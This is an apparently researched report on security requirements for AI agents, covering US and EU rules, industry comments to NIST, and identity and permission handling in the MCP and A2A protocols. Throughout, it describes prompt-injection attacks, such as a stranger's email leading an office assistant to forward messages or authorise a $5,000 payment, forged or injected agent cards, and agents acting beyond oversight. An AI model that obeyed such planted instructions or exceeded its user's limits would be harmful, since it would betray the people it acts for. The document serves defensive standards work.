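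The order changed the name but not the systems it covers. MeriTalk's *Trump Orders Agencies to Replace ‘AI’ With ‘Super Intelligence’* explains that the order defines SI as the technologies that already count as AI under federal law, although "superintelligence" usually means a machine far more capable than any human. An assistant that books a tasting with a caterer is therefore an SI system. Agencies do not have to revise earlier regulations, contracts or other historical documents. The overlay project kept the same five use cases.

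This means anyone searching for US work on agent security now has to use two sets of terms. The identity project, for example, has "AI" in the title of its concept paper and "SI" in the title of its web page. The SP 800-53 catalogue also already used SI for its System and Information Integrity family of controls, so in an overlay for SI systems, the "SI" in SI-10, a control on checking inputs, does not stand for super intelligence.

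The order could have a larger effect later. It gave the president's science adviser 60 days to propose a legal definition of SI and consider whether that definition should modify or replace the existing definition of AI. If Congress adopted a different definition, federal rules could cover a different range of systems.

### Practices for agents that get out of control

The US has published some finished guidance on agents under the new terminology. NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (October 2026) contains ten voluntary practices for preparing for incidents, detecting them, responding, recovering and reporting. The practices are mainly for organisations that train or test highly capable agents on long tasks with little human supervision, though the agencies say they may also suit organisations that deploy such agents.

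An agent's uninstructed actions count as a control incident only if they are significant and compromise either the operator's limits on its task or the means of human oversight. The document's practices include notifying the government and verifying containment before restarting an agent, but the document is voluntary.

NIST also plans more general work on incidents. According to MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map*, the agency intends to update SP 800-61, its main guidance on incident response, and is considering one part on cybersecurity incidents and another on misuse, malfunction and unintended actions. It also plans guidance on incidents involving autonomous agents and will examine how organisations should log and monitor AI systems. More than 400 people took part in the workshop behind these plans.

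### European law

The EU's AI Act, Regulation 2024/1689, bases its duties on what a system is for and has no separate category for agents. An agent that screens job applications is normally high-risk because the Act lists employment as a sensitive area, while an assistant that books a caterer is not, even if both run on the same model and can access the same mailbox.

Article 15 of the Act requires high-risk systems to have an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. They must resist outsiders' attempts to alter their use, outputs or performance. The article lists several attacks, including tampering with training data and inputs designed to make a model err. It does not mention prompt injection, but an email that makes a recruitment agent reject all candidates but one would seem to fit the general wording. Other articles require automatic event records and effective human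 oversight. These are binding versions of the logging and approval practices in published guidance, but the Act doesn't specify which of an agent's tool calls need approval.

Since August 2025, Article 55 has separately required developers of the most capable general-purpose models to test those models against attack and protect them from theft and tampering. These duties concern the model, so they do not specify how a deployer should configure the harness or which tools the agent may use.

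The duties for high-risk AI systems were originally due to begin in August 2026. An amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the sensitive uses that the Act lists, such as recruitment, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products already covered by EU safety law. The National Law Review reported in July 2026 that the amending law had entered into force.

The delay was partly because the technical standards were late. European standards bodies write harmonised standards at the Commission's request. Once the Commission has cited a standard in the EU's Official Journal, a company that follows it is presumed to meet the corresponding part of the law. Without a standard, each company has to work out for itself what an "appropriate" level of cybersecurity is. The standards bodies CEN and CENELEC have been drafting a standard, prEN 18282, for Article 15's cybersecurity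 requirements. The draft is for AI systems in general. In October 2025 the two bodies adopted measures to speed up their AI standards, aiming to have the main ones ready by the end of 2026.

The Cyber Resilience Act, Regulation 2024/2847, covers software and connected devices on the EU market, whatever their purpose. It would normally cover an AI office assistant that a company installs on its computers, but generally not one that runs purely as an online service. It also covers remote processing that an installed product needs to work. Manufacturers have had to report actively exploited vulnerabilities since 11 September 2026, with a first warning due within 24 hours. The main security requirements start on 11 December 2027.

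Those requirements include protection from unauthorised access, secure default settings and a limited attack surface. Manufacturers must also supply products "without known exploitable vulnerabilities", on the basis of a risk assessment. Makers of agents may find this hard to do, because prompt injection is well known and exploitable, and if David C of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre is right, nobody can fully remove it from a language model. It is unclear from the Act's wording whether a regulator would accept strict limits on what the agent can do as adequate, or would treat each successful attack as a vulnerability that the maker has to fix.

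### International bodies and China

ETSI, a European standards organisation, has gone further than most in setting security requirements for AI. In January 2026 it announced EN 304 223, a standard with 13 principles for securing AI models and systems. Its requirements use "shall" and "should", and one of them limits an AI system's permissions on other systems to what it needs to function. That rule suits agents well, although ETSI wrote the standard for AI generally. The standard is voluntary, and following it does not give the presumption of conformity that a harmonised standard under the AI Act would.

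In 2025, the international bodies ISO and IEC had a draft of ISO/IEC 27090, a guidance document on security threats to AI systems. Their better-known ISO/IEC 42001 is a management-system standard for AI.

The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) has received proposals that explicitly address AI agents. One from 2025 would extend OAuth so that an agent can show it is acting for a particular user. These proposals are Internet-Drafts, which anyone may submit and which expire after six months unless renewed or replaced. Many never become standards, so a supplier that claims to support one may be describing a text that the IETF has neither adopted nor endorsed.

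*AI Standards for Global Impact*, a 2025 report from the International Telecommunication Union (ITU, a UN agency), recommends that security standards for multi-agent systems start with the governance of single agents. It also concludes that protocols such as MCP and A2A need guidance from institutions and policymakers, despite their rapid progress. It suggests that platforms keep a basic inventory of each agent's identity, owner, connections and degree of autonomy, because organisations may soon have too many agents to register each one in full. Platform providers and their customers would have to share this data consistently, which the report identifies as an obstacle.

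China marks mandatory national standards GB and recommended ones GB/T. The recommended standard GB/T 45654-2025 took effect in November 2025. It sets basic security requirements for generative AI services, which produce text, images and other content. An AI office assistant also sends mail and changes files, so a standard for generated content covers only part of what can go wrong.

| Body | Document | Status | Binding? | Specific to agents? |
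|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIST | AI Agent Standards Initiative | Launched February 2026 | No | Yes |
| NIST's NCCoE | Practice guide on agent identity | Planned; project collecting comments in November 2026 | No | Yes |
| NIST | Control overlay for agents, NISTIR 8605D | No draft on the project page in December 2026; series due in 2027 | No, though federal agencies must use the underlying catalogue | Yes |
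| NIST, NSA and CISA | Key practices for incidents | Published October 2026 | No | Yes |
| European Union | AI Act, high-risk duties | Start December 2027 and August 2028 | Yes | No |
| European Union | Cyber Resilience Act | Reporting since September 2026; main duties from December 2027 | Yes | No |
| CEN and CENELEC | prEN 18282 | In drafting in 2025; main AI standards due by the end of 2026 | No, but would help to show compliance with the AI Act | No |
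| ETSI | EN 304 223 | Announced January 2026 | No | No |
| ISO and IEC | ISO/IEC 27090 | In draft in 2025 | No | No |
| IETF | Internet-Drafts on agent authorisation | Proposals without formal standing | No | Yes |
| China | GB/T 45654-2025 | In effect since November 2025 | No, recommended | No |

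## Why security requirements have not been agreed

Official standards for agents are still in preparation partly because companies, researchers and trade groups disagree about what to require. The fullest record of that disagreement is their responses to a request for comment that NIST's CAISI issued on 8 January 2026. It asked about threats to agents, security practices, how to assess agents, how to control the environments they act in, and how the government should help. Comments closed on 9 March.

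### What the comments show

Published counts of the comments differ by more than a factor of ten. Just after the deadline, the trade publication Cybersecurity Dive reported more than 930 in the public docket. Zenity, which sells security software for agents, counted over 500 detailed submissions. *Securing AI Agent Systems*, a Technology Policy Institute digest (Wallsten and Oh Lam, 2026), counted just over 80 "substantive comments".

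These figures probably count different sets of comments. The highest seems to include everything that organisations and individuals filed, since the docket numbers in Wallsten and Oh Lam's list run up to 532, close to Zenity's count. CAISI had promised to post only relevant comments that arrived in time. The lowest figure counts only the comments that Wallsten and Oh Lam judged substantive, which came mostly from companies, trade associations and research groups. A claim about what most commenters want therefore depends on which comments the writer read.

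On 18 May, NIST published its own analysis, *Summary Analysis of Responses to the Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations* (Riggs, Hamin and colleagues, 2026). It reports wide agreement among commenters that agents bring new security threats and that concerns about these threats are holding back adoption. Commenters also widely agreed that basic cybersecurity principles still apply but need adapting. They asked the government to offer implementation guidance, help organisations share information and promote standards.

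Wallsten and Oh Lam report that commenters generally treated indirect prompt injection as the main threat, and that several wanted at least one deterministic check outside the model. The commenters most often recommended least privilege, isolation and supervision while the agent runs. Some asked for shared resources. Google wanted benchmarks designed for agents, and Lockheed Martin wanted a public database of AI vulnerabilities like the one for ordinary software flaws.

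According to Zenity, most commenters preferred to extend existing frameworks, but they disagreed about which framework to start from, what to change and how strong a role the government should take. Zenity's writer used an AI tool to sort the submissions, and the company sells its own remedy, so its summary deserves some caution. The individual comments show the same pattern, though, and suggest several reasons for it.

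### No test shows that a model resists every attack

Buyers of an AI office assistant would like a guarantee that no email can make it act against its user, but nobody knows how to check this. The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Response to CAISI RFI on Agentic Security* (2026) describes this kind of attack, prompt injection, as "currently unsolved". A tester can prove that an agent is vulnerable by finding one email that works, but a thousand failed emails are much weaker evidence that it is secure, because an attacker can write anything and revise it after each failure.

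A single pass also proves little because an agent's behaviour varies. Princeton's *RFC AI Agent Security* reports that the same agent often produces different outcomes when it repeats a task under identical conditions. It gives the example of an airline's agent that approves a refund in three of five identical attempts.

Whoever writes a requirement therefore has to prescribe protective measures or limit the damage that a successful attack can do. For the office assistant, the two versions might read:

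- **Scanner rule:** The harness MUST scan every incoming email for instructions to AI systems and remove any it finds before the model reads the email.
- **Address rule:** Mail MUST NOT leave the assistant for an address that the employee has not approved, whatever the model outputs.

To check the scanner rule, a tester only has to confirm that the scanner exists and runs. But the rule would pass a product whose scanner misses most attacks and fail a safer product that has no scanner and cannot send mail at all. A minimum detection rate would help only if everyone agreed which attacks to test. Wallsten and Oh Lam note that two research groups cited adaptive attacks that beat such defences more than 90% of the time.

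A tester can check the address rule without fooling the model, by replacing it with a short script that always tries to email a stranger and seeing whether any mail leaves. Makers can meet the rule by using a list of approved addresses, adding an approval prompt or removing the sending tool. However, like a plan approved in advance, the rule would not stop a planted instruction from making the agent misuse its reply to the caterer, for instance by accepting a bad quote.

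A stricter requirement would block more attacks but make the assistant less useful. The Frontier Model Forum's *Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents* describes a proposal to stop any agent from combining access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and the ability to communicate externally. Compliance would be fairly easy to check, but the office assistant needs all three to find the caterer's quote and reply to it.

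Trade groups generally prefer rules about outcomes. CCIA, which represents computer and communications companies, wants the government to define the required safety outcomes and leave the design to industry. Cybersecurity Dive reports that TechNet, another technology trade group, cited aviation, where regulators set standards for outcomes without mandating uniform designs. Such rules work when someone can measure the outcomes; otherwise, makers are left to judge their own products. CCIA says methods for evaluating agents are in their infancy and that the lack of standardised testing is a significant barrier to adoption.

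Some guarantees against prompt injection are possible. The Frontier Model Forum describes CaMeL, a design that turns the user's request into a program written in a restricted language. A separate interpreter runs the program, tracks where each piece of data came from and enforces security rules. Because the interpreter provides the guarantee, it does not depend on the model recognising an attack. The Forum adds that deterministic controls like this may not give the desired balance between security and usefulness on their own. The lack of a reliable test is a good reason for having no agreed requirement that models resist injection, but a weaker one for having so few requirements for the software around them.

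### One word for very different systems

In its comment to NIST, Anthropic (2026) wrote that the term "AI agent" has no rigorous, settled definition and that this is in some ways healthy, because developers are still experimenting. The systems it lists include chat assistants that run code, agents that browse the open web, programming agents and groups of agents that work in parallel. CAISI's definition covers them all, because it requires only at least one generative model and software that gives the model tools for taking discretionary actions.

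A security rule that suits one agent may make another useless. Cutting off internet access could be sensible for a programming agent that works in one folder, but it would leave a browsing agent unable to do anything. Anthropic points out that a programming assistant confined to a sandbox needs less protection than an agent that can change a company's live systems.

The lack of a definition of "agent" does not have to prevent agreement on security requirements. Many commenters would deal with the variety of agents by matching the rules to the risk. Wallsten and Oh Lam found versions of this idea in comments from ServiceNow, Docusign, Intuit and Okta. Docusign gave the example of an agent that renews a million-dollar contract without a checkpoint. NIST's general catalogue of controls already covers equally varied systems. A rule could also avoid the word "agent" and apply to any software in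 which a language model can send mail.

Someone still has to decide which actions are risky. CCIA would require human approval for consequential actions, such as financial transfers and system changes, but not for routine ones, such as retrieving information or comparing documents. Its examples don't include sending an email. Most emails are harmless, but some commit a company to pay, such as an email accepting a caterer's quote.

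### Several companies behind one agent

Suppose the office assistant forwards the employee's messages to a stranger. The developer could have trained the model to resist more attacks, and the harness maker could have blocked unapproved addresses. The mail tool's supplier could have offered a version without forwarding, and the deployer could have switched forwarding off. Since any of these measures might have prevented the leak, each company can plausibly argue that another should have acted.

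The Frontier Model Forum acknowledges in its issue brief that developers have more work to do against prompt injection. It gives deployers more concrete tasks: sandboxing, least privilege, monitoring, checks on inputs and outputs and, where appropriate, audit logs. Anthropic's comment lists almost the same tasks for deployers. This division is reasonable because the deployer decides what the agent can reach. It also suits model developers, since the duties that an auditor could most easily check fall on their customers.

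Deployers can't do all of this without information from their suppliers. CAISI asked what documentation from developers would help the companies that build on their models, and which disclosures might create new vulnerabilities. CCIA supports clear documentation of a model's safety limits but warns that mandatory public disclosure could give attackers a roadmap. A deployer may therefore be responsible for a risk that its supplier has reason not to describe in full.

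Long supply chains are common in other industries, and they don't usually prevent standards. Carmakers buy brakes from other companies and agree in contracts who is responsible if the brakes fail. The Frontier Model Forum suggests a similar division for agents, with separate guidance for each party on the parts it controls. But ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps* reports that a NIST workshop in May identified a need for stronger contract terms on incident notification and vendor responsibilities.

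A contract also can't guarantee that a model and a harness will be safe together, even if each meets its own requirements. The Forum explains that a prompt injection may do little harm in a tightly sandboxed agent but lead to stolen data in one with broad access to files and credentials. Someone would have to test the finished agent, and the deployer may be the only party that sees the whole agent.

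### Products change faster than standards

An agent can change without its deployer doing anything. Anthropic warns in its comment that the operator of a remotely hosted tool can alter what the tool does after a customer has approved it. If the supplier of the office assistant's calendar tool did this overnight, the previous day's test report would no longer describe the system in use.

Reaching consensus takes much longer, because drafting, public comment and revision let the people who must follow a standard object before it is adopted. In its bulletin of 9 November 2026, NIST (2026) announced a draft report that defines terms for attacks on agents and for ways to mitigate them. The draft is open for comment until 18 December, and NIST intends it to provide a common language for later standards and practice guides. Ten months after CAISI's request, NIST was still consulting on vocabulary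 and had not published a draft of its security controls for agents.

The Cybersecurity Coalition, an industry group, expects governance to struggle to keep up with new models and new uses for them, according to the Center for Cybersecurity Policy's summary of its comment. The Coalition concludes that standards bodies should develop guidance early and revise it often. This seems reasonable for rules that do not depend on the latest model. A rule that an agent's credentials must expire after a set time could remain valid for several generations of models, while a list of attacks that every agent must withstand might be out of date within months. The pace of change therefore better explains why there is no agreed list of attacks than why there is no agreed time limit for credentials.

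### Cost, liability and market position

Companies have money at stake in the wording of NIST's guidance, even though they don't have to follow it. Wallsten and Oh Lam argue that a published NIST standard would probably become a benchmark for reasonable care in negligence lawsuits. They also expect federal purchasing requirements and insurers' criteria to incorporate it. The law firm Pillsbury expects NIST's work to influence purchasing, supplier checks and possibly regulators' expectations.

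A precise rule carries more legal risk for companies than a vague one. If NIST recommended that an agent's access expire after 15 minutes, a company that allowed a day might have to defend that choice in court. According to Cybersecurity Dive, the American Bankers Association and the Bank Policy Institute asked for voluntary guidance that did not prescribe "a single implementation approach". Banks may have sound technical reasons for wanting this flexibility, but such guidance would also give plaintiffs fewer definite rules to cite.

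The cost of complying with a standard would fall most heavily on small companies. ACT, an association of app developers, warned that guidance could shut out small developers if it assumed the resources of the largest technology companies. Wallsten and Oh Lam found no other commenter who raised this problem directly.

The choice of a standard could also decide which products sell. Several companies want NIST to treat agents as identities in their own right, and some are promoting their own designs for this. GoDaddy, which sells internet domain names, proposed a domain-based naming service for agents. Wallsten and Oh Lam argue that if NIST chose one company's design, every other company would have to build around it and the winner would have a lasting advantage.

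Self-interest only partly explains the lack of agreement. Wallsten and Oh Lam doubt that any single company could dictate the standard, because the comments came from many parts of the industry and no part is concentrated enough. In its comment, Anthropic argues that market incentives broadly favour better security, since large companies and regulated industries want protection before they use agents for sensitive work. But these incentives only work if buyers can tell which product is safer. Without an agreed measure of agent security, a vendor can gain as much from confident sales claims as from improving its product.

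### Four views on what to do

One view is that existing frameworks are enough. CCIA holds that existing voluntary frameworks and consumer protection law provide a baseline. Help Net Security's *How to use NIST and ISO frameworks to govern AI agents* argues that NIST's AI Risk Management Framework and ISO/IEC 42001 already provide the structure that security teams need. It recommends that every agent have an owner, a purpose, limited access and a date for review or retirement. This is useful advice that a company can act on immediately, even if it doesn't know how many agents it has. But both frameworks concern how a company manages its risks, so it could follow them without finding out whether its AI office assistant would follow instructions in a stranger's email.

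Other commenters believe that agents need new requirements. *Agent Security RFI*, from the think tank Center for a New American Security, argues that organisations now have to trust a system's judgement as well as its execution, and that the field lacks mature frameworks for this. The Foundation for American Innovation, another think tank, wants a standard way to decide who may use the most powerful cyber capabilities. It argues that restricting a model's behaviour is not enough to secure highly capable agents.

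Anthropic supports this view by criticizing NIST's existing documents. The US definition of a cybersecurity incident depends on something happening "without lawful authority". Anthropic describes an agent with no access to email that passes on a message by editing a calendar invitation. The user never intended this, but the agent has permission to edit the calendar, so the definition doesn't clearly apply. Anthropic also points out that all seven sample incidents in NIST's main incident response guide involve an attacker, and that NIST's guide to secure development of generative AI does not cover deployment. NIST has since planned guidance on unintended actions, so it seems to accept at least part of this criticism. Anthropic acknowledges that unintended actions are hard to define in advance because they depend on context and on what the user wanted. It therefore asks NIST to develop shared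 terms before anyone writes a strict test.

The two sides are closer than they first appear. Wallsten and Oh Lam found that commenters, including Amazon, Microsoft and many others, most often asked NIST to add material on agents to its existing frameworks. The Cybersecurity Coalition also sees agents as an evolution of AI, with work needed on what makes them different. NIST's planned control overlay follows this approach, but commenters could still disagree about how much it should add.

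Supporters of a minimum baseline want some requirements now, even if better ones come later. Zenity proposes requiring every agent used by the US government to pass a policy check before acting. High-stakes operations would also need a kill switch and a way to undo actions. It suggests a timetable of 12 to 18 months. Zenity would probably benefit from such a rule, but its main argument is reasonable. Critical services already use agents, so waiting could mean writing the rules after a serious accident.

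Two US computing research organisations, the Computing Community Consortium and the Computing Research Association (CCC and CRA, 2026), make the narrower proposal that NIST turn "human-in-the-loop" into specific, testable practices for programming agents. These would include named roles, points at which a person must approve the agent's work, and ways to measure whether the oversight is adequate. The measurements would matter because a baseline that required only an approval button could encourage companies to do no more than add one.

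The opposing concern is that early rules could entrench weak methods. TechNet warned that rigid or premature mandates could "freeze security approaches in place" before anyone knows which work best. Anthropic is similarly concerned about prescriptive rules that lock in particular designs, although it also wants NIST to fill the gaps in its own documents. Under the scanner rule, for example, a company with a limited budget would buy the required scanner even if a better defence were available. The address rule carries less of this risk because makers could change their design whenever they found a better one.

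Waiting can also entrench weak methods. Anthropic points out that companies are now building the infrastructure for widespread use of agents, before attackers with strong financial incentives have tested it. Once thousands of products depend on one way of connecting to tools or passing on a user's permission, changing it could be as hard as changing a rule adopted early.

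## How agent protocols handle identity and permission

Many products already depend on MCP to connect agents to tools and on A2A to connect agents to each other. Both protocols mark their rules on identity and permission as MUST, SHOULD or MAY, which shows where they leave the choice to developers.

The first and largest choice MCP leaves to developers is whether to check a caller's permission at all. Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026) makes this check, called authorization, optional for every implementation. Waxell's *MCP Server Authentication* (2026) points out that a server can therefore let anyone use its tools and still conform to the protocol. About two in five of the live remote servers in a May 2026 survey did let anyone use their tools. The authorization rules don't specify which tools need protection, though open access may be fine for some, such as those that provide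 public weather data. A web-based server that does check permission SHOULD follow MCP's method, which means the method is recommended but not required. The requirements described below bind only the developers who adopt it.

### Host, client and server

An MCP connection involves three pieces of software. The host is the application the user works with, such as an AI office assistant. It runs a client for each outside connection, and each client connects to a server that offers tools, such as a calendar. Tabata (2026), in *Authorization in MCP 2026-07-28*, stresses that these parts may belong to several organisations, so a single request can depend on several separate trust relationships.

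The authorization rules are for servers that a client reaches over the web. Servers that run on the user's own computer and exchange text directly with the host SHOULD NOT follow them. These local servers take their credentials from the computer's settings instead, so their security depends largely on how well the user protects the machine.

### From first contact to a tool call

Suppose the office assistant has found the caterer's quote and now needs to put the tasting in the employee's calendar. An outside company runs the calendar's MCP server, which the assistant has never contacted. *The Anatomy of MCP Authorization* (Dissanayaka, 2026) follows a similar request, for a document in a company's file store, under the 28 July 2026 revision.

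The client first sends its request without a credential. The calendar server refuses, and the client finds a document that names the authorization server, which logs users in and issues tokens. The calendar server MUST publish this document, and the client MUST use it. The client then fetches a second document that describes the authorization server's addresses and features. Dissanayaka explains that with this procedure the agent doesn't have to guess where to ask for permission, which also makes it harder for someone to direct the agent to the wrong place. MCP does not specify how the authorization server works internally or who runs it.

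Next, the client has to identify itself. If the two companies already have a relationship, the client uses an ID they arranged in advance. Otherwise, Model Context Protocol's *Client Registration* (2026) recommends using a web address as the ID. At that address, the assistant's maker publishes a document with the client's name and the addresses where the authorization server may send replies. The authorization server must check that the ID in the document matches the web address exactly and that the reply address in the request is on the list. An older method, in which each client registers itself automatically, remains as a fallback.

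This kind of ID identifies the assistant as a product but, as Dissanayaka points out, does not authenticate a particular running copy. It therefore falls short of the separate identity for each agent that NIST and the five-country guidance call for. It is also weaker for programs on a user's own computer. They receive replies at "localhost", an address that means "this machine", and other programs on the machine can use the same address to impersonate them. Model Context Protocol's *Authorization Security Considerations* (2026) states that the published document cannot prevent this impersonation by itself. The authorization server MUST show the user where the reply will go and SHOULD add a warning for localhost addresses.

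The client then opens the employee's browser at the authorization server, where she logs in and approves scopes, which are named permissions such as reading a calendar or adding entries. The calendar server SHOULD specify which scopes the request needs, and the client SHOULD request only those. If the server doesn't specify any, the client should request every scope on the server's published list. Under MCP, that list is meant to be short, but each server's developers decide what goes on it and how much each scope covers, so one calendar company might offer permission to add entries while another offers only full control of the calendar.

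Two checks protect the reply that follows her approval. The client MUST use PKCE, which stops anyone who intercepts the one-time code in the reply from exchanging it for a token. If the authorization server doesn't advertise support for PKCE, the client MUST stop. The second check guards against a mix-up attack, in which a hostile authorization server tricks the client into sending it a code that an honest one issued. The client MUST record which authorization server it expects a reply from and compare that with the name in the reply. However, including the name is only a SHOULD for authorization servers, and if a server neither includes it nor advertises that it does, the client proceeds without the check. The maintainers expect to make it a MUST in a later revision.

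When the client exchanges the code for a token, it MUST name the calendar server as the only place where it will use the token. The authorization server can then issue a token that is valid only there. Without this limit, a dishonest server could take a token it received and use it at another service that trusts the same issuer. The limit works only if the authorization server supports it, which MCP cannot guarantee, but the client must name the calendar server either way. Tokens SHOULD be short-lived, but the rules do not specify a lifetime.

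Finally, the client calls the calendar tool and includes the token, as it must with every request. The calendar server MUST check that the token was meant for it and reject any other. If the server calls another service, such as one that stores the entries, it MUST NOT forward the employee's token and has to get a separate one. If the token doesn't cover the action, the server SHOULD refuse and name the missing scope, and the client SHOULD ask the employee for it. The new request also includes the scopes the client requested earlier, so the assistant's access tends to grow as it works.

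### Why the MCP rules changed

Most of these rules are recent. MCP's first version, released in November 2024, had no comprehensive framework for authorization. The developers added one based on OAuth 2.1 in the next revision, according to the Model Context Protocol (2025) changelog for 26 March 2025. The Model Context Protocol (2025) authorization text of that date made authorization optional, and the July 2026 revision repeats the wording.

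The March rules expected clients to look for the token-issuing service at the MCP server's own address. This was awkward for companies that already had a central login system. In June 2025, the developers therefore separated the two roles, so that an MCP server checks tokens and an authorization server issues them. They also required clients requesting a token to name the server it is for, to prevent malicious servers from obtaining access tokens, according to the Model Context Protocol (2025) change list. Dissanayaka calls confusion over where a token is valid the most common exploit in production, but gives no figures.

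The November 2025 revision of the Model Context Protocol dealt mainly with clients and servers that have no prior relationship. Automatic client registration had forced authorization servers to keep a record of every client that contacted them, including agents that ran only once. The project behind the protocol published a proposal to use web addresses as client IDs, on the grounds that trust could come from the client's internet domain instead. The revision also let clients request scopes in stages (Model Context Protocol change list, 2025) and made the stronger form of PKCE mandatory. Auth0's *Model Context Protocol Nov 2025 Specification Update* (2026) adds that clients had to get the user's explicit consent before installing or running a local server.

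The Model Context Protocol (2026) change list for 28 July 2026 includes the check against mix-up attacks and a rule against clients reusing their registration credentials with a different authorization server. It also deprecates automatic sign-up. Under a policy adopted in the same revision, a deprecated feature stays in the specification for at least twelve months. This gives companies time to change their products, but it also lets two products both support MCP while registering clients in different ways.

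Each revision made it harder to steal a token or use it in the wrong place. None of them made authorization compulsory.

### How an A2A agent describes itself

In A2A, an agent publishes a description called an agent card at a standard web address. According to Google Cloud's developer reference, *Package lf.a2a.v1*, the card includes the agent's name and description, the addresses where other agents can reach it, its capabilities and the security schemes it accepts.

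A2A lets each agent set its own login requirements. Red Hat (2025) explains that the protocol treats agents like ordinary business applications. An agent declares on its card which credentials it accepts, such as an OAuth token, and the calling agent puts a matching credential in the header of every web request. The card must not contain the credentials themselves, and A2A doesn't specify how the calling agent obtains them. A2A therefore has no equivalent of MCP's detailed procedure for discovery, registration and consent, so developers have to arrange those steps separately.

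*A2A v1.0* (Ghumare, 2026) describes two attacks that use false agent cards. In one, the attacker copies a trusted agent's card and changes only the address, so that other agents send their tasks to the attacker. In the other, a form of prompt injection, the attacker hides instructions in the card's descriptions, which the calling agent feeds to its model before the agents start working together.

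A digital signature protects clients against altered cards. The publisher puts the card into a fixed format, so that differences in spacing or order don't matter, and signs the result with a private key. A client with the matching public key can detect any later change to the card. Version 0.3 introduced the signature field in 2025, and version 1.0 specified how to produce and check a signature. *A2A Protocol 1.0 at the Gateway* notes that signing is still optional.

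Sources differ on what a signature proves. The Agentic AI Foundation's *A2A joins AAIF's open agentic stack* (2026) presents signed cards as a form of "cryptographic identity verification". Ghumare argues that signing protects the card's integrity but does not settle identity, because the client still has to decide whether it trusts the organisation that holds the key. His reading is safer, because a fraudster can sign a card with their own key and the signature will be valid. A signature also does not make the card's text safe to put in a prompt.

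### Who governs the protocols

Anthropic introduced MCP in November 2024 and gave it to the Agentic AI Foundation in December 2025. That foundation is part of the Linux Foundation, a non-profit that hosts shared software projects. Google launched A2A in April 2025 and donated it to the Linux Foundation. IBM's competing protocol merged into A2A in August 2025, and A2A's first stable version, 1.0, came out in March 2026. On 17 August 2026, the Agentic AI Foundation announced that A2A was joining it too. Axios' *Google-backed agentic A2A protocol gets a new home* (2026) reports that such open standards could let businesses mix agents and tools from different providers without building each connection themselves.

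The foundation had 247 member organisations in August 2026, with Alibaba, Visa and Wells Fargo among the newest (Linux Foundation, *Agentic AI Foundation Welcomes 57 New Members*, 2026). Anyone who wants to change MCP must write a formal proposal and find a sponsor for it. A2A publishes the proceedings of its technical steering meetings. Ghumare thinks the practical benefit is that developers know where people will debate the next incompatible change, which matters because version 1.0 of A2A broke software written for version 0.3.

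Shared governance prevents one vendor from changing a protocol to suit its own products. But the members include many companies that would have to implement any optional protection that became compulsory, and neither protocol has legal force.

### How a user's limits get lost

The rules described so far mostly concern one connection at a time. The harder problem arises when one agent hands work to another.

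Suppose the caterer asks for a deposit. The employee may spend up to $500 of her company's money. Her office assistant uses A2A to send the payment request to the company's purchasing agent, which uses MCP to call a payment tool. The purchasing agent works for every department, so its own account can pay up to $20,000.

The assistant logs in to the purchasing agent with its own credential. A2A carries the caller's identity in the web request's header, not in the message. *A2A Protocol 1.0 at the Gateway* notes that the authenticated caller may be a coordinating service while the work is for a particular user. Unless the developers of both agents have agreed on a way to pass on the employee's identity, the purchasing agent can identify only the assistant. The purchasing agent then calls the payment tool with its own token. The payment tool confirms that the token is valid, was issued for this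 tool and allows payments up to $20,000. The request does not identify the employee or include her $500 limit.

Now suppose a stranger posing as the caterer sends an email with instructions for any assistant that reads it to arrange a $5,000 deposit. If the assistant obeys, it passes the instruction to the purchasing agent, which pays. The purchasing agent has become a confused deputy, even though every login and token in the chain was genuine.

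Forwarding the employee's own token down the chain would preserve her identity, but each server that received the token could try to use it elsewhere. MCP therefore forbids servers to pass tokens on. As a result, the next request no longer identifies her unless developers add another way to transmit her identity. tianpan.co's *OAuth in MCP* (2026), a developer's blog post from May, points to an open request for MCP to support this. It claims that every business integration is "currently improvising" at this step. That is one developer's impression, but it is consistent with the gap in MCP's rules.

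MCP's guidance uses "confused deputy" for a narrower problem with proxy servers that connect many clients to an outside service under a single ID. Once a user has approved the proxy, the outside service may not ask her again when an attacker's client connects through the same proxy, so the attacker can get access she never agreed to. MCP therefore requires the proxy to get her consent for each newly registered client. This is a good fix for that problem, but it would not have stopped the $5,000 payment, because nobody in that chain registered a false client or stole a token.

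A2A could help by letting an agent pause a task when it needs a credential or a person's approval. If the caller is also an agent, it can pause its own task and pass the request up the chain until it reaches a person. Ghumare explains that credentials should travel over a separate channel, because every agent in the chain could otherwise read them, and that agents must not assume a credential obtained during one pause covers later messages. In the example, though, the purchasing agent's account can already pay $5,000, so the agent would pause only if its developers had told it to.

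### Proposals for carrying identity and limits along the chain

Identity specialists have several ways to tackle this problem, most of which they began developing before AI agents became common. The basic one is token exchange, an IETF standard from 2020. An agent sends the token it received to the authorization server and requests a new one for the next step. The new token can identify both the user and the agent acting for the user. It can also list any earlier agents, but only for the record. Under the standard, a service considers only the user and the current agent when deciding whether to allow a request.

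| Mechanism | What it would add to the payment chain | Maturity |
|---|---|---|
| Token exchange | A new token for each step that names the employee and the current agent | IETF standard since 2020 |
| Workload identity | Proof of which program is calling, without a stored password | In use in cloud systems; IETF work on wider rules was in draft in 2025 |
| Identity assertion grant | The employer's confirmation that this employee may use this service through this agent | IETF draft in 2025; optional extension to MCP |
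| Transaction token | A short-lived, signed record of the employee and her original request | IETF draft in 2025 |
| Rich authorization request | Permission for a specific payment instead of payments in general | IETF standard since 2023 |

Workload identity gives a running program a credential it can use to prove its identity. The payment tool could verify that a call came from the purchasing agent, but not whom the agent was acting for. This is probably the most mature of these ideas in practice, because companies already use it for ordinary software.

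With an identity assertion grant, the employer's login system issues a signed statement about the employee and the application she is using. Another service's authorization server accepts that statement and issues a token, so the employee does not have to approve every connection herself. Auth0, which sells identity software, calls this Cross App Access and explains that it shifts authorization from the individual to the organisation. Employees would see fewer prompts, and administrators could end an agent's access in one place, but an employee may never see which connections her assistant has. *Breaking MCP at the Identity Layer*, by the security vendor SlashID, argues that four gaps remain after this change, and that "every token is valid" in all of them.

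Transaction tokens address the loss of context more directly. When the employee's request enters the company's systems, a central service would issue a signed token recording who she is and what she asked for. Each internal service would pass the token on unchanged, and the payment tool could compare the payment with the original request. The proposal is for services that already trust the same issuer, usually inside one company, so it would help less when the second agent belongs to someone else.

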